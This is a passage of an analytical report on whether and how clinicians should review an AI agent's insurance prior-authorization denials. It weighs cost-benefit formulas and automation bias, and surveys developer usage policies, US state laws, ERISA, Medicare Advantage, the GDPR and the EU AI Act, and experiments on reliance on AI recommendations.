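An insurer can't safely leave every approval to a later audit, because the costs can be enormous. According to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, synthetic products for severe or chronic wounds, rose from $509.6 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, and federal inspectors reported unusual billing and several cases of fraud. Wrong approvals can't explain most of that increase. Traditional Medicare seldom required prior authorization, and the average price per service, which KFF notes prior authorization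 doesn't directly affect, rose by 820% while use rose by 84%.

### When a gate is worth its cost

For a recommended denial, a gate does more good than harm if

k·p·(1−r)·L > c + (1−p)·w·H

The left side is the average loss that the reviewer prevents. It multiplies her catch rate, k, by the chance that the denial is wrong, the chance that nobody would have corrected it later, and the patient's loss. The right side is the cost of reviewing the case plus the average loss she causes by reversing sound denials. The values below are invented for a request like Keller's.

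| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the recommended denial is wrong | 0.10 |
| r | Chance that an appeal or audit later corrects a wrong denial | 0.20 |
| L | Loss to the patient if a wrong denial stands | $3,000 |
| w | Chance that the reviewer wrongly reverses a sound denial | 0.02 |
| H | Cost of that reversal | $1,000 |
| c | Cost of review and delay, per case | $40 |

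With a catch rate of 0.8, the reviewer prevents 0.8 × 0.10 × 0.80 × $3,000 = $192 of loss per recommended denial. The gate costs $40 + 0.90 × 0.02 × $1,000 = $58, so it is worth having. With a catch rate of 0.1, she prevents only $24 of loss, and the gate costs more than it saves.

The break-even catch rate is about 0.24, so a clinician who catches three in ten wrong denials would barely justify the expense. The result depends heavily on L, the dollar value of the harm a wrong denial does to the patient, and nobody can price weeks of pain precisely. If L were more than $7,250, a catch rate of 0.1 would be enough.

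The insurer pays most of the $58, while patients get the $192. An insurer that considered only its own costs wouldn't build this gate, which is a practical reason to require one by law. The incentive can be even worse. KFF reports that contractors in the WISeR pilot can earn a share of the savings from denials.

By the same reasoning, an insurer might leave approvals ungated. Suppose 5% of recommended approvals are wrong, a later audit recovers half the money, and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors but wrongly refuses 1% of the sound requests. For a $1,000 injection, she saves $20 per case, while the gate costs $40 in review and delay, plus about $23 in harm to the patients she wrongly refuses. If the price were $21,200, the average that KFF found for a skin-substitute service in 2024, and nothing else changed, she would save $424 per case, far more than the gate's cost of about $63.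 Unequal harm therefore justifies approving Keller's injection automatically, but not every expensive treatment.

A clinician who is less accurate than the agent can still be useful, because she only has to check the agent's work. The gate is worthwhile if the benefit of the errors she catches outweighs her time and the errors she adds. Her review becomes less valuable as agents improve. With the values in the table and a catch rate of 0.8, the gate stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 3% of recommended denials are wrong.

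An insurer that wants to drop the gate on these grounds should have to show that its own error rate is that low, because a rate measured elsewhere may not apply to its cases. Humpherys and Jones illustrate the problem with a hypothetical model that reads breast scans. When a clinic with more suspicious cases uses the model unchanged, the cancer risk corresponding to the same output rises from 2.5% to 4.6%.

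Delay also counts against the gate. In a July 2025 poll that KFF cites, 24% of insured adults said their insurer had delayed their care in the past two years. The median response to a non-urgent request in 2025 took about one day, but that figure mixes approvals with denials, so it is a poor guide to how long a denial takes. If approvals skip the gate, only the people the agent would have refused wait for a reviewer. For a patient in Keller's position, waiting a day for a correction is much better than having to appeal, though a long backlog would change this. With a catch rate of 0.8, the gate remains worthwhile until review and delay cost more than $174 per case.

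The formula assumes that the gate doesn't affect appeals. If a clinician's name on the letter discourages patients from appealing, fewer of the errors the gate misses get corrected. Suppose the catch rate is 0.1 and the name cuts the chance of later correction from 0.20 to 0.10. The average loss to patients is then $243 per recommended denial, compared with $240 without a gate, so a gate this weak would harm patients even if it cost nothing to run.

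### A queue of proposed denials

Automating only the approvals also changes what the reviewer sees. Medicare Advantage insurers fully approved more than 90% of requests in 2024, so a clinician who handled every request would find a denial unusual. Once the agent has cleared the approvals, she sees only proposed denials. If 10% of them are wrong, she will usually be right to sign, and after signing thirty in a row she may stop looking for errors.

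This objection is serious because wrong denials do more harm, and the split could make reviewers worse at catching them. In the injection example, the gate would no longer be worth having if the catch rate fell from 0.8 to 0.2. The insurer could tell its agent to refer doubtful cases without making a recommendation, but the clinician would still know that every case in her queue had failed the test for approval. An insurer that starts automating approvals should measure its reviewers' catch rate again, since the old rate came from a different mix of cases.

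### What AI developers require

An insurer that builds its agent on a commercial model also has to follow the developer's usage policy. The most detailed of these policies is Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (version effective November 12, 2026). It covers AI recommendations in 11 areas, including insurance, credit, employment, housing and public benefits, and specifically names prior authorization.

Before anyone acts on such a recommendation, a qualified person with the authority to change it must "meaningfully review" it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a licence if the law requires one for that work. The reviewer remains responsible for the decision, and the person affected must also be told that AI was involved.

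Anthropic waives human review for some decisions that are "wholly favorable" to the individual, where the law allows. These are paying an insurance claim, approving coverage or prior authorization for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a health service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. The list doesn't include loans, jobs or tenancies, so a person must review those approvals too. That makes sense, because advancing one job applicant can mean rejecting another, and a loan can ruin a borrower who can't repay it. Anthropic bans the use of its models to make or suggest court decisions on detention, sentencing or conditional release, even with human review.

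Anthropic's *Usage Policy update* of August 2025 applied the high-risk requirements only to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses, so an insurer could have argued that its internal review tool was exempt. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents its new wording on high-risk uses as a clarification, but that wording leaves much less room for the argument.

OpenAI's *Usage policies*, effective from November 20, 2026, prohibit automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include insurance, credit, employment, housing and medicine, and the rule covers any step that materially affects a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. It has no general exception for favourable decisions, so, read literally, it might stop an insurer from letting an OpenAI model authorise injections on its own unless OpenAI had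 agreed to an exception. The rule also doesn't specify who must do the review or when. OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies*, which covers ChatGPT Agent, calls only for "human involvement" in decisions on credit, employment, housing and insurance.

Google, like Anthropic, treats harmful decisions differently from helpful ones. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) requires human supervision for automated decisions that have a "material detrimental impact" on individual rights in fields such as employment, healthcare, finance and insurance. But supervision needn't mean an approval gate. An insurer might claim to meet the requirement by having a manager watch the denial rate without ever seeing Keller's file.

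xAI's terms of October 2026, as ConductAtlas' *Provision record* reproduces them, include a clause on "high-stakes automated decisions" about credit, jobs, insurance and medical care. In an earlier version of xAI's *Terms of Service*, nearly the same clause appeared among examples of breaking laws or regulations. That placement leaves it unclear whether xAI meant to ban such decisions outright or only where they were illegal.

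Developers have limited ways to enforce any of this. Anthropic monitors the use of its models and can suspend a customer's access, but the text that passes through a model doesn't normally show whether a clinician later opened a fax.

### Decisions that are hard to classify

Most refusals are easy to recognise as adverse decisions, but an insurer can also leave a patient or doctor worse off without refusing anything outright.

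If a doctor requests 14 therapy sessions and the insurer approves 10, KFF counts the decision as a denial. About 27% of the denials in its 2024 figures were partial. Anthropic doesn't treat a partial approval, a reduced amount or an approval with conditions as wholly favourable, so a person has to review it. If the claims system records the case as "approved" and sends everything with that status past the gate, the agent can remove four sessions without a person signing off. The system should compare the outcome with the original request instead.

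Downcoding means paying for a cheaper service than the doctor billed. Suppose Keller's doctor bills for an injection with X-ray guidance and the insurer pays for one without it. Keller has already had her injection, so the doctor bears the loss first, although Keller may share it if the doctor can bill her for the difference. A person should probably review the payment because it is a reduced amount. But Anthropic exempts fixed rules that a model applies without exercising judgment about the individual. A rule to pay the lower rate whenever the X-ray image is missing might be exempt. If the model has to read the record to decide whether the doctor used X-ray guidance, it is exercising judgment, and a mistake could cost the doctor money.

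Delay counts as adverse by definition, but every request takes some time. A sensible test is whether the agent's output makes a patient wait longer than she otherwise would. Moving her to the back of a three-week queue would count, but a day in the ordinary queue wouldn't. Anthropic includes setting triage or waitlist priority among its high-risk uses, though it isn't clear that this covers an insurer's internal queue.

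A request for more information can spare the patient a denial if documents are missing. But it works against the patient if the insurer already has the document or closes the case when nobody replies.

Whether a fraud flag amounts to an adverse decision depends on what it triggers. Suppose the agent notices that Keller's doctor bills for far more injections than his colleagues and flags his claims. If an investigator reads the flag while the insurer keeps deciding his patients' requests as usual, Keller is not yet affected. If the flag automatically suspends every request from his office, she has to wait because of a suspicion about her doctor. That suspension is an adverse decision and needs a signature, even if the insurer classes the flag as internal analysis. The reviewer would also need to see Keller's own file, since she may need the injection even if her doctor overbills.

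## What the law counts as a human decision

State and federal rules require a person to take part in many denials on medical grounds, but they differ in how much that person has to do. Keller's insurer can therefore put a clinician's name on every denial and still be unsure whether it has complied with the law. One test case is a clinician who signs the denial after reading only the agent's summary of Keller's file ("two weeks of treatment found, four required"), without opening the fax.

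State laws apply four main tests. From weakest to strongest, they prohibit denials based solely on AI, require a qualified person to make or review the denial, require that person to use independent medical judgment, and prohibit an automated system from making the decision even in part. Several states combine these tests, so each state appears below under its most distinctive rule.

### AI may not be the sole basis

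Nebraska's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) provides that an AI-based algorithm "shall not be the sole basis" of a decision to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Iowa's *House File 2635* lets AI do the initial review of a request but forbids using it as "the sole basis" for a decision to deny, delay or downgrade the request. Iowa's definition of a downgrade includes moving an urgent request to the standard track, so an insurer whose agent did that on its own would break the rule even if nobody had refused the treatment.

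Neither bill defines "sole basis". Keller's insurer could argue that its denial rests on both the agent's output and a clinician's agreement. Keller could reply that the clinician knew nothing about her except what the agent reported, so the agreement was not a separate basis. Keller's reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because on the insurer's reading any clinician's signature would satisfy it. But the insurer's reading would be hard to defeat in practice, since a regulator would have to show that the clinician considered nothing besides the agent's output.

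Both states also require the reviewer to have certain qualifications. In Nebraska, the denial must be made by a physician or, if the person requesting the treatment isn't a physician, by a clinician in the same or a similar specialty. Iowa will require a reviewer from the same or a similar specialty as the requesting doctor. The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) gives July 1, 2026 as the Iowa law's effective date, but the reviewer requirement covers only requests made from January 1, 2027.

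Both acts require whoever hears an appeal to read the medical records, but neither expressly requires this of the person who makes the first denial. In Nebraska, for example, the appeal physician must "consider all known clinical aspects" of the treatment, including the relevant records the patient's doctor sent. A regulator could argue that nobody can properly make a medical decision without reading the file. The insurer could answer that the legislature included the duty for appeals and left it out for first denials. On the insurer's reading, Keller is entitled to have someone read as far as page 31 only if she appeals.

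Nebraska gives patients better protection against delay. If the insurer misses its deadline, which is seven days for a non-urgent request, the treatment is automatically authorised. The deadline runs from the day the insurer has "all necessary information", so repeated requests for documents could still hold up a decision. The law also bars insurers from rewarding or penalising reviewers based on how many denials they issue.

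### A qualified person must make or review the denial

An earlier text of the Georgia General Assembly's *S. B. 444* would have barred AI from being the sole basis of an adverse determination. The final version, *Senate Bill 444*, takes effect in January 2027. It bars AI systems from issuing a denial until a person has conducted a review "in which a clinical peer participates", and AI may not "supersede the judgment" of that peer.

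Georgia's statute requires a clinical peer to participate but doesn't define participation. This is a weaker requirement than the licensed provider's review and approval that Holland & Knight's *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes. If the clinician reads the summary and agrees with it, the agent hasn't superseded her judgment, because the two don't conflict. Her signature would then probably satisfy the statute.

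California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, also requires a qualified person but specifies what that person must consider. An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide medical necessity, and must do so by "reviewing and considering" the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Washington has required much the same since June 2026, according to the National Law Review.

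The clinician who reads only the summary would probably fail this test. She has reviewed the agent's account of Keller's history, which omits six weeks of physiotherapy. Her insurer might still argue that California doesn't forbid reviewing a history in summary form. Indiana rules out that argument for one kind of decision. An insurer there may not rely solely on an automated tool to downcode a claim on grounds of medical necessity unless an employee or contractor has first reviewed the patient's medical record, according to a survey of state bills on Mondaq (2026), a legal news site.

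### The reviewer must use independent medical judgment

Since July 2026, Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025) has required an insurer's medical director to "individually review the denial" before the insurer denies care as not medically necessary. The director must "exercise independent medical judgment" and may not "rely solely on recommendations from any other source". An ordinary staff clinician's signature would therefore not be enough, even if she had read the file carefully.

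The Arizona law doesn't mention AI, but the version that passed the House would have forbidden insurers to use AI to deny a claim or a prior authorization when the decision involved medical judgment. The American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) notes that the bill went through several versions before a rule about the medical director replaced the ban. The final rule allows AI to recommend denials, but it applies beyond AI, so a director who copies the recommendation of a nurse or an outside contractor also breaks it.

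From January 2027, the Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) will impose a similar test, with an exception. A reviewer who doesn't know the patient's condition may consult a specialist who does, and the requirement of independent medical judgment then no longer applies. The reviewer still may not base a denial solely on anyone else's recommendation, including the specialist's.

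A medical director who reads only the agent's summary clearly fails Arizona's test, because she is relying only on a recommendation from another source. She can pass by also checking the covering letter that the agent cited. She has then looked at original evidence and made up her own mind, even though she still hasn't read page 31.

Neither state defines "independent". It could mean that the reviewer is free to disagree with the agent, or that she forms her view before she sees the agent's answer. Neither law prohibits the insurer from showing her the recommendation first. Arizona directs her to review "the denial", while California directs her to consider the patient's history. For Keller, California's list may be the better protection, although Arizona's wording sounds stricter.

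A bill in the Hawaii Legislature would require the reviewer to consider the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances, and would also forbid relying solely on AI or any other source. Mondaq describes two Pennsylvania bills that would go further by requiring the reviewer to document her assessment. One was still before the legislature in July 2026.

### An automated system may not decide even partly

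Texas's SB 815, enacted in 2025, has the strongest wording but is also the hardest to interpret. It forbids using an automated decision system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". It applies to health plans issued or renewed since January 2026 and exempts administrative support and fraud detection. The act defines an automated decision system as an algorithm that uses data to "make, suggest, or recommend" certain decisions, so Keller's agent clearly is one. It is harder to tell whether an agent that recommends a denial has partly made it.

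An insurer can reasonably argue that Texas legislators meant to allow recommendations, because they struck out "recommend" from an earlier version of the bill. As introduced, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* was a sole-basis rule much like Nebraska's. A Senate committee replaced it with a much harsher version, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* (2025), which would have banned using such a system "in any way to suggest, recommend, generate, provide, make, or assist in making" a denial. Of those verbs, the enacted ban keeps only "make".

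Keller's lawyer would argue that the word "partly" must prohibit something. If the agent may find the facts, apply the criteria and propose the result, it is hard to think of a partial decision the law would still prohibit. The exemption for administrative support also suggests that other uses may be prohibited, and few people would call a proposed denial administrative.

If the clinician reads only the summary, her signature on Keller's denial is risky on either reading of the law. On the lawyer's reading, the denial would be unlawful however careful she was, because the agent would already have made part of the decision. The insurer reads the law as allowing the denial if the clinician really makes it, but a clinician who reads only the summary has taken both the facts and the conclusion from the agent.

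The Texas Department of Insurance proposed rules in 2026 to implement the act. The rules require denials to be consistent with the ban but don't explain what "partly" covers, and the department's summary of the act omits the word. A cautious insurer could limit its agent to sorting and indexing the 40 pages. It might still be unclear whether the insurer complied if the index listed "conservative treatment: two weeks", since the clinician would have little left to decide.

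### The steps Florida would have required

None of these laws sets out a procedure for checking the agent's work. Florida came close to enacting one. The Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026) covered insurers, health maintenance organisations and workers' compensation carriers. The bill expressly allowed AI to recommend denials, but whenever AI had helped to process a claim, a "qualified human professional" had to do three things before denying or reducing it:

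1. analyse the facts of the claim and the terms of the policy "independently of any artificial intelligence system";
2. review the accuracy of the AI system's output;
3. determine that the claim isn't payable, or that the insurer should pay less.

The House passed the bill, but it died in the Senate Rules Committee in March 2026. Its text referred to claims, so it might not have covered a prior authorization request such as Keller's.

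If it had, the clinician who read only the summary would have broken the first two requirements. She couldn't have analysed the facts independently, because the agent supplied them all, and she couldn't have checked the finding of two weeks without opening the record. The clinician who stopped at the covering letter would also have fallen short, because she let the agent choose which page she read. A reviewer who met the bill's requirements would have had a good chance of finding the physiotherapy notes.

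One weakness of the Florida bill was that it didn't require the reviewer to finish her analysis before seeing the recommendation. Another was that it defined a qualified professional as someone with legal authority to adjust or deny the claim, so a claims adjuster with no medical training could qualify. Florida would have been stricter than Georgia about the steps of a review but less strict about who could do it.

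### Plans that state law does not reach

Whether any state test protects Keller depends on who pays for her treatment. If she works for a large company, its health plan may be self-insured, meaning that the employer pays for treatment from its own funds and hires an insurer only to administer the plan. A federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), generally prevents states from applying their insurance laws to such plans. Most Americans with employer coverage are in self-insured plans.

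State legislators write their laws with this limit in mind. Another part of Nebraska's act, on genetic and other biomarker tests, applies to self-funded plans only "to the extent not preempted by federal law". RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws*, a summary of seven state laws from 2026, lists one that excludes self-insured ERISA plans. A company can therefore use the same agent to administer two plans in one state and be subject to the state's AI rule for only one of them.

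ERISA's claims rules put human review at the appeal stage. The plan must give Keller specific reasons for a denial. If she appeals, someone other than the first decision-maker must review the case without deferring to the first decision, and must consult a health professional if the case depends on medical judgment. The rules don't expressly require a clinician for the first denial, so an agent might issue it alone. The people who run the plan would still owe Keller legal duties of care and loyalty.

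Medicare Advantage has stricter federal rules, which displace nearly all state regulation of the plans except licensing and solvency rules. Before a plan denies care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise must review the decision. The plan must also base the decision on the patient's medical history, her doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. CMS says plans may use AI to assist, but according to Silverboard and colleagues' summary of its position, the tools must account for the individual patient's condition and her doctor's recommendations.

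In Keller's case, these rules cover the evidence behind the decision as well as the reviewer's credentials. A qualified physician who signed after reading only the summary would have reviewed the denial in some sense, but the signature wouldn't fix the plan's reliance on an incomplete account of the patient's history.

Congress could also override the state laws for the plans those laws now cover. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. Silverboard and colleagues reported in May 2026 that Congress had yet to pass significant legislation on AI in healthcare. In July, the National Law Review was still advising insurers on state laws due to take effect in January 2027 and mentioned no federal law that would displace them.

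### When a recommendation is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Automated decisions that use health data face tighter limits and usually require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

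Human involvement therefore works differently under the GDPR than in Nebraska or Arizona, where a person must take part in the denial. Under the GDPR, a decision falls outside Article 22 if a person is properly involved; otherwise the company needs an exception. Both systems give companies a reason to have someone sign a decision without properly taking part in it, and then call the decision human.

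The EU Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score that estimated how likely she was to repay. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA disclosed only general information and said it only supplied scores, while its customers made the decisions.

The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The EU court was also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the borrower would have to seek an explanation from a bank that didn't know how the score worked, while the agency that did know would have no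 duty to give her one.

This doesn't match the distinction between recommending and deciding that engineers build into an agent. If an insurer in Europe refused nearly everyone an agent like Keller's recommended refusing, the recommendation might legally count as the decision. Withholding tools from the agent and using separate credentials wouldn't change that, because the court looked at how the score influenced the outcome, not at who had the power to refuse.

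The judgment may not apply when one insurer both runs the agent and employs the reviewer. SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, and the gap that worried the court is smaller within a single company. The court also didn't define "strongly". If the reviewer nearly always agrees with the agent, that is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which of them made the decision, because a reviewer who judged each case independently would also usually agree with an accurate agent.

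### What makes involvement meaningful

Data protection regulators have said more than American legislatures about what a reviewer must be able to do. The EU authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decisions state that a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

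The UK has since put a similar idea into statute. Under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, says in its AI guidance that reviewers should weigh and interpret a system's recommendation rather than routinely apply it. They should also consider all the available input data and other relevant factors.

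For Keller's clinician, authority means she can authorise the injection herself. She wouldn't have it if only a manager could reverse the agent, or if her supervisor questioned every override but never an approval. Competence means she understands both spinal pain and the agent's weaknesses, such as its trouble with badly scanned pages. A specialist who doesn't know about that weakness may have less reason to look for page 31 than an experienced claims nurse.

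To have enough information, the clinician must have access to the fax itself and be expected to use it. She therefore also needs enough time to consider it. The guidelines set no minimum number of minutes, but nobody can consider all the relevant data in a 40-page file in 30 seconds. An insurer that gives its clinicians 60 such files an hour makes meaningful involvement impossible, regardless of their qualifications or its written policy.

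The clinician who reads only the summary may have the authority and the competence, but she hasn't considered all the relevant data. Under the European guidelines, Keller's denial would probably count as solely automated despite the signature. California's privacy regulations, whose rules on automated decisions apply from January 2027, use a similar test for decisions that don't concern medical necessity. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

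### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

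None of this amounts to a general requirement for an approval gate. A supervisor who can see what the system is doing and switch it off might satisfy Article 14 without approving individual decisions. Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

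Keller's agent might not count as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those used for hiring, credit scoring, and deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits and services, including healthcare. But for private health insurance, it includes only systems for risk assessment and pricing. An agent that decides whether a policy covers an injection does neither in the ordinary sense. A private insurer could therefore argue that Article 14 doesn't apply to the agent, though it probably would if a public health service used the same one.

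The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, the GDPR remains the main EU-wide rule on whether a person was properly involved in such a decision.

### Hiring and credit

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates automated tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's discretion in screening candidates for jobs or promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this when the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

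The second of these covers more than a sole-basis rule would. A recruiter who reads every CV but gives the agent's ranking more weight than any other factor is still using a regulated tool. The law doesn't require a human decision in that case, but the employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. An employer that does this may reject 250 applicants automatically without breaking this law.

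American credit law requires even less human involvement. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids discrimination and requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. These must be the reasons that actually led to the refusal. But the regulation doesn't require a person to review the application, so a bank could let its agent refuse a loan unaided. In Europe, the same refusal would fall under Article 22 of the GDPR.

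### What the insurer has to prove

A rule about how a clinician reviews a file is hard to enforce if nobody can tell whether she followed it. For each regime, the table shows what the insurer must record or disclose about a denial, and whether the signature of a qualified person who had read only the summary would be enough to comply.

| Regime | Main record or disclosure | Is the signature enough? |
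|---|---|---|
| Nebraska | Reasons that cite the written criteria; a general disclosure that the insurer uses AI | Probably |
| Iowa, from 2027 | Signed reasons and an attestation of the reviewer's qualifications | Probably |
| Georgia, from 2027 | Nothing specific to AI | Probably |
| California | Reasons, with the name and telephone number of the professional responsible | Probably not |
| Arizona | Reasons, and an internal record of the responsible medical director | No |
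| Utah, from 2027 | A detailed explanation; a general disclosure that the insurer uses AI | No |
| Texas | Reasons, clinical basis and source of the criteria | Doubtful |
| Florida's failed bill | Reviewer's identity, date and time, and the basis of the denial, including any AI output | No |
| Medicare Advantage | Specific reasons | Probably not |
| GDPR | Evidence that a person was meaningfully involved, if the company relies on that | No |

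Under most of these laws and proposals, the clinician who read only the summary could still complete the required paperwork correctly. Iowa's attestation describes her board certifications, expertise and education but not what she read. Texas's proposed rules would add her name or national provider number to the denial letter. Even Florida's bill, which required an independent analysis, would have accepted a name, a time and a documented basis as the record of that analysis, and the agent could have drafted the basis.

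Arizona has strengthened the duty but dropped a signature requirement. The medical director who denied a treatment used to have to sign the written denial, according to a summary from the Arizona House of Representatives. A separate law ended that requirement in September 2025. Insurers must still keep internal records that identify the director responsible, according to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*. Keller loses little from the change, because neither the signature nor the record shows whether the director read the file.

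A Louisiana bill would have required a physician who had "personally reviewed the medical record" to sign every denial and take responsibility for the clinical judgment. The signature would have attested to a specific fact, which an investigator could have checked against the log of who had opened the file. The state Senate withdrew the bill in May 2026.

The GDPR puts more of the burden on the company, which must be able to show that it complies. The EU guidelines advise companies to record how much a person is involved in a decision and at what stage. An insurer that claimed its reviewers were meaningfully involved would need evidence of what they saw, how long they had and whether they could depart from the recommendation.

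Some American regulators can look for similar evidence. Regulators in Nebraska and Texas can audit an insurer's automated review system at any time. Insurers in Maryland must report each quarter how many denials they issued and whether AI played a part, and those in Washington must report the percentage of prior authorization denials that AI aided. The Alabama Legislature's *SB63* requires insurers to make an annual certification about the AI they use, which, according to Mondaq, includes periodic reviews of its accuracy. Maryland's figures would show a sudden rise in denials, which the state's commissioner may investigate, but they would not reveal wrong denials if the number stayed steady and a qualified clinician signed each one.

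## How professionals use AI recommendations in experiments

In experiments, researchers show professionals, or students standing in for them, cases whose right answers the researchers have already established. They give some participants an AI's recommendations, then compare everyone's decisions with the answers. This lets them tell which decisions were wrong, which a regulator can't do by counting signed denials.

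### Why accuracy alone misleads

Most experiments on how professionals use AI recommendations report accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right. Accuracy can rise even when reviewers catch a smaller share of the wrong recommendations. An approval gate depends more on that share, the catch rate, and on the share of sound recommendations that reviewers wrongly reverse.

Suppose the hypothetical clinician who corrected three of ten wrong denials and reversed two of 90 correct ones had also judged the same 100 files without the agent.

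| | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions on all 100 files | 80 | 91 |
| Right decisions on the 10 files where the agent is wrong | 7 | 3 |
| Wrong decisions on the 90 files where the agent is right | 17 | 2 |

The agent raises her accuracy from 80% to 91%, but it also leads her to wrongly deny four more patients in Keller's position. Working alone, she would have authorised seven of the ten injections that the agent wrongly refused, and with the agent she authorises three. The insurer benefits from the gain in accuracy, because she authorises 15 fewer injections that fail its criteria. A study that measured only overall accuracy would not show the additional wrong denials.

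The three figures are linked. If p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, k the catch rate and w the share of sound recommendations that the reviewer reverses, then

accuracy = (1 − p)(1 − w) + p·k

With the clinician's values for p and w, her accuracy would be 88% if she caught no errors and 98% if she caught them all. If only 2% of the recommendations were wrong, catching all the errors instead of none would raise her accuracy by just two points. Accuracy is therefore a weaker indicator of whether anyone is checking the agent when the agent makes fewer errors.

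Some researchers do measure the two kinds of mistake separately, under other names. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks at cases in which a person first decided differently from the AI. It defines over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations that people switched to, and under-reliance as the share of right recommendations that they didn't switch to. These measures can't be calculated from an ordinary approval queue, because a clinician who sees the agent's proposal before she opens the file never makes a first decision without it.

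### Law students reviewing debt cases

In default judgments, as in prior authorization, the person who stands to lose is usually absent. When a person who is sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can rule for the creditor without hearing the other side. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) reports that defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. The court's attorneys spend an average of about four minutes per case checking more than a dozen legal requirements. The files the researchers collected averaged 55 pages, and some were scanned images.

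The court was already missing serious errors without AI. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects serious enough to block judgment, and the court had granted all six.

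The team built an assistant on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The assistant converts the scanned pages to text, finds the pages relevant to each requirement and extracts quotations and tables. A program confirms that each extract appears in the file. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and links its explanation to the highlighted passages.

The researchers recruited 66 law students and trained them for 80 minutes, using a course that a court attorney helped design. They randomly assigned the students to two groups in separate rooms. Both groups had the same files, the same checklist covering seven requirements and a limit of ten minutes per case, but only one group saw the assistant's recommendations. If a student ran out of time, the website marked the unanswered items as satisfied. Each student received 12 cases, and the analysis compares 204 case evaluations from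 each group.

The students with the assistant judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those without it, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. They also took 26% less time per requirement. Five of the seven requirements had at least one defect.

| Requirement | Defects | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Defects found without AI | Defects found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
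| Last payment proven, and within the time limit for suing | 32 | 78% | 88% | 91% | 97% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 85% | 92% | 68% | 63% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 90% | 91% | 61% | 94% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 86% | 95% | 79% | 86% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 88% | 93% | 50% | 50% |

For the debtor's address, accuracy rose but students found fewer defects, as in the invented table. The drop was only one defect out of 19, so it isn't evidence that the assistant made students worse at finding them. The rise in accuracy from 61% to 94% is also fragile, because Worledge and colleagues trace it to only one or two cases.

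Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Students who rejected a case over the payment date were right 41% of the time without the assistant and 57% of the time with it. Students found only slightly more of the defects that should have blocked judgment, nine of 11 with the assistant compared with eight without it.

The assistant on its own was right on 87% to 98% of cases, depending on the requirement. When it was wrong, the students corrected it more often than not. But students working without it did somewhat better on those same cases, so its wrong recommendations probably led some students to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Worledge and colleagues chart the counts for each requirement but don't give a single catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that students corrected, and readers can't calculate it from the accuracy figures. For the debtor's address,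 the assistant was right 89% of the time and the students who used it were right 92% of the time. Those figures are consistent with a catch rate of about 27% if the students never reversed a correct recommendation, and about 68% if they reversed one in twenty.

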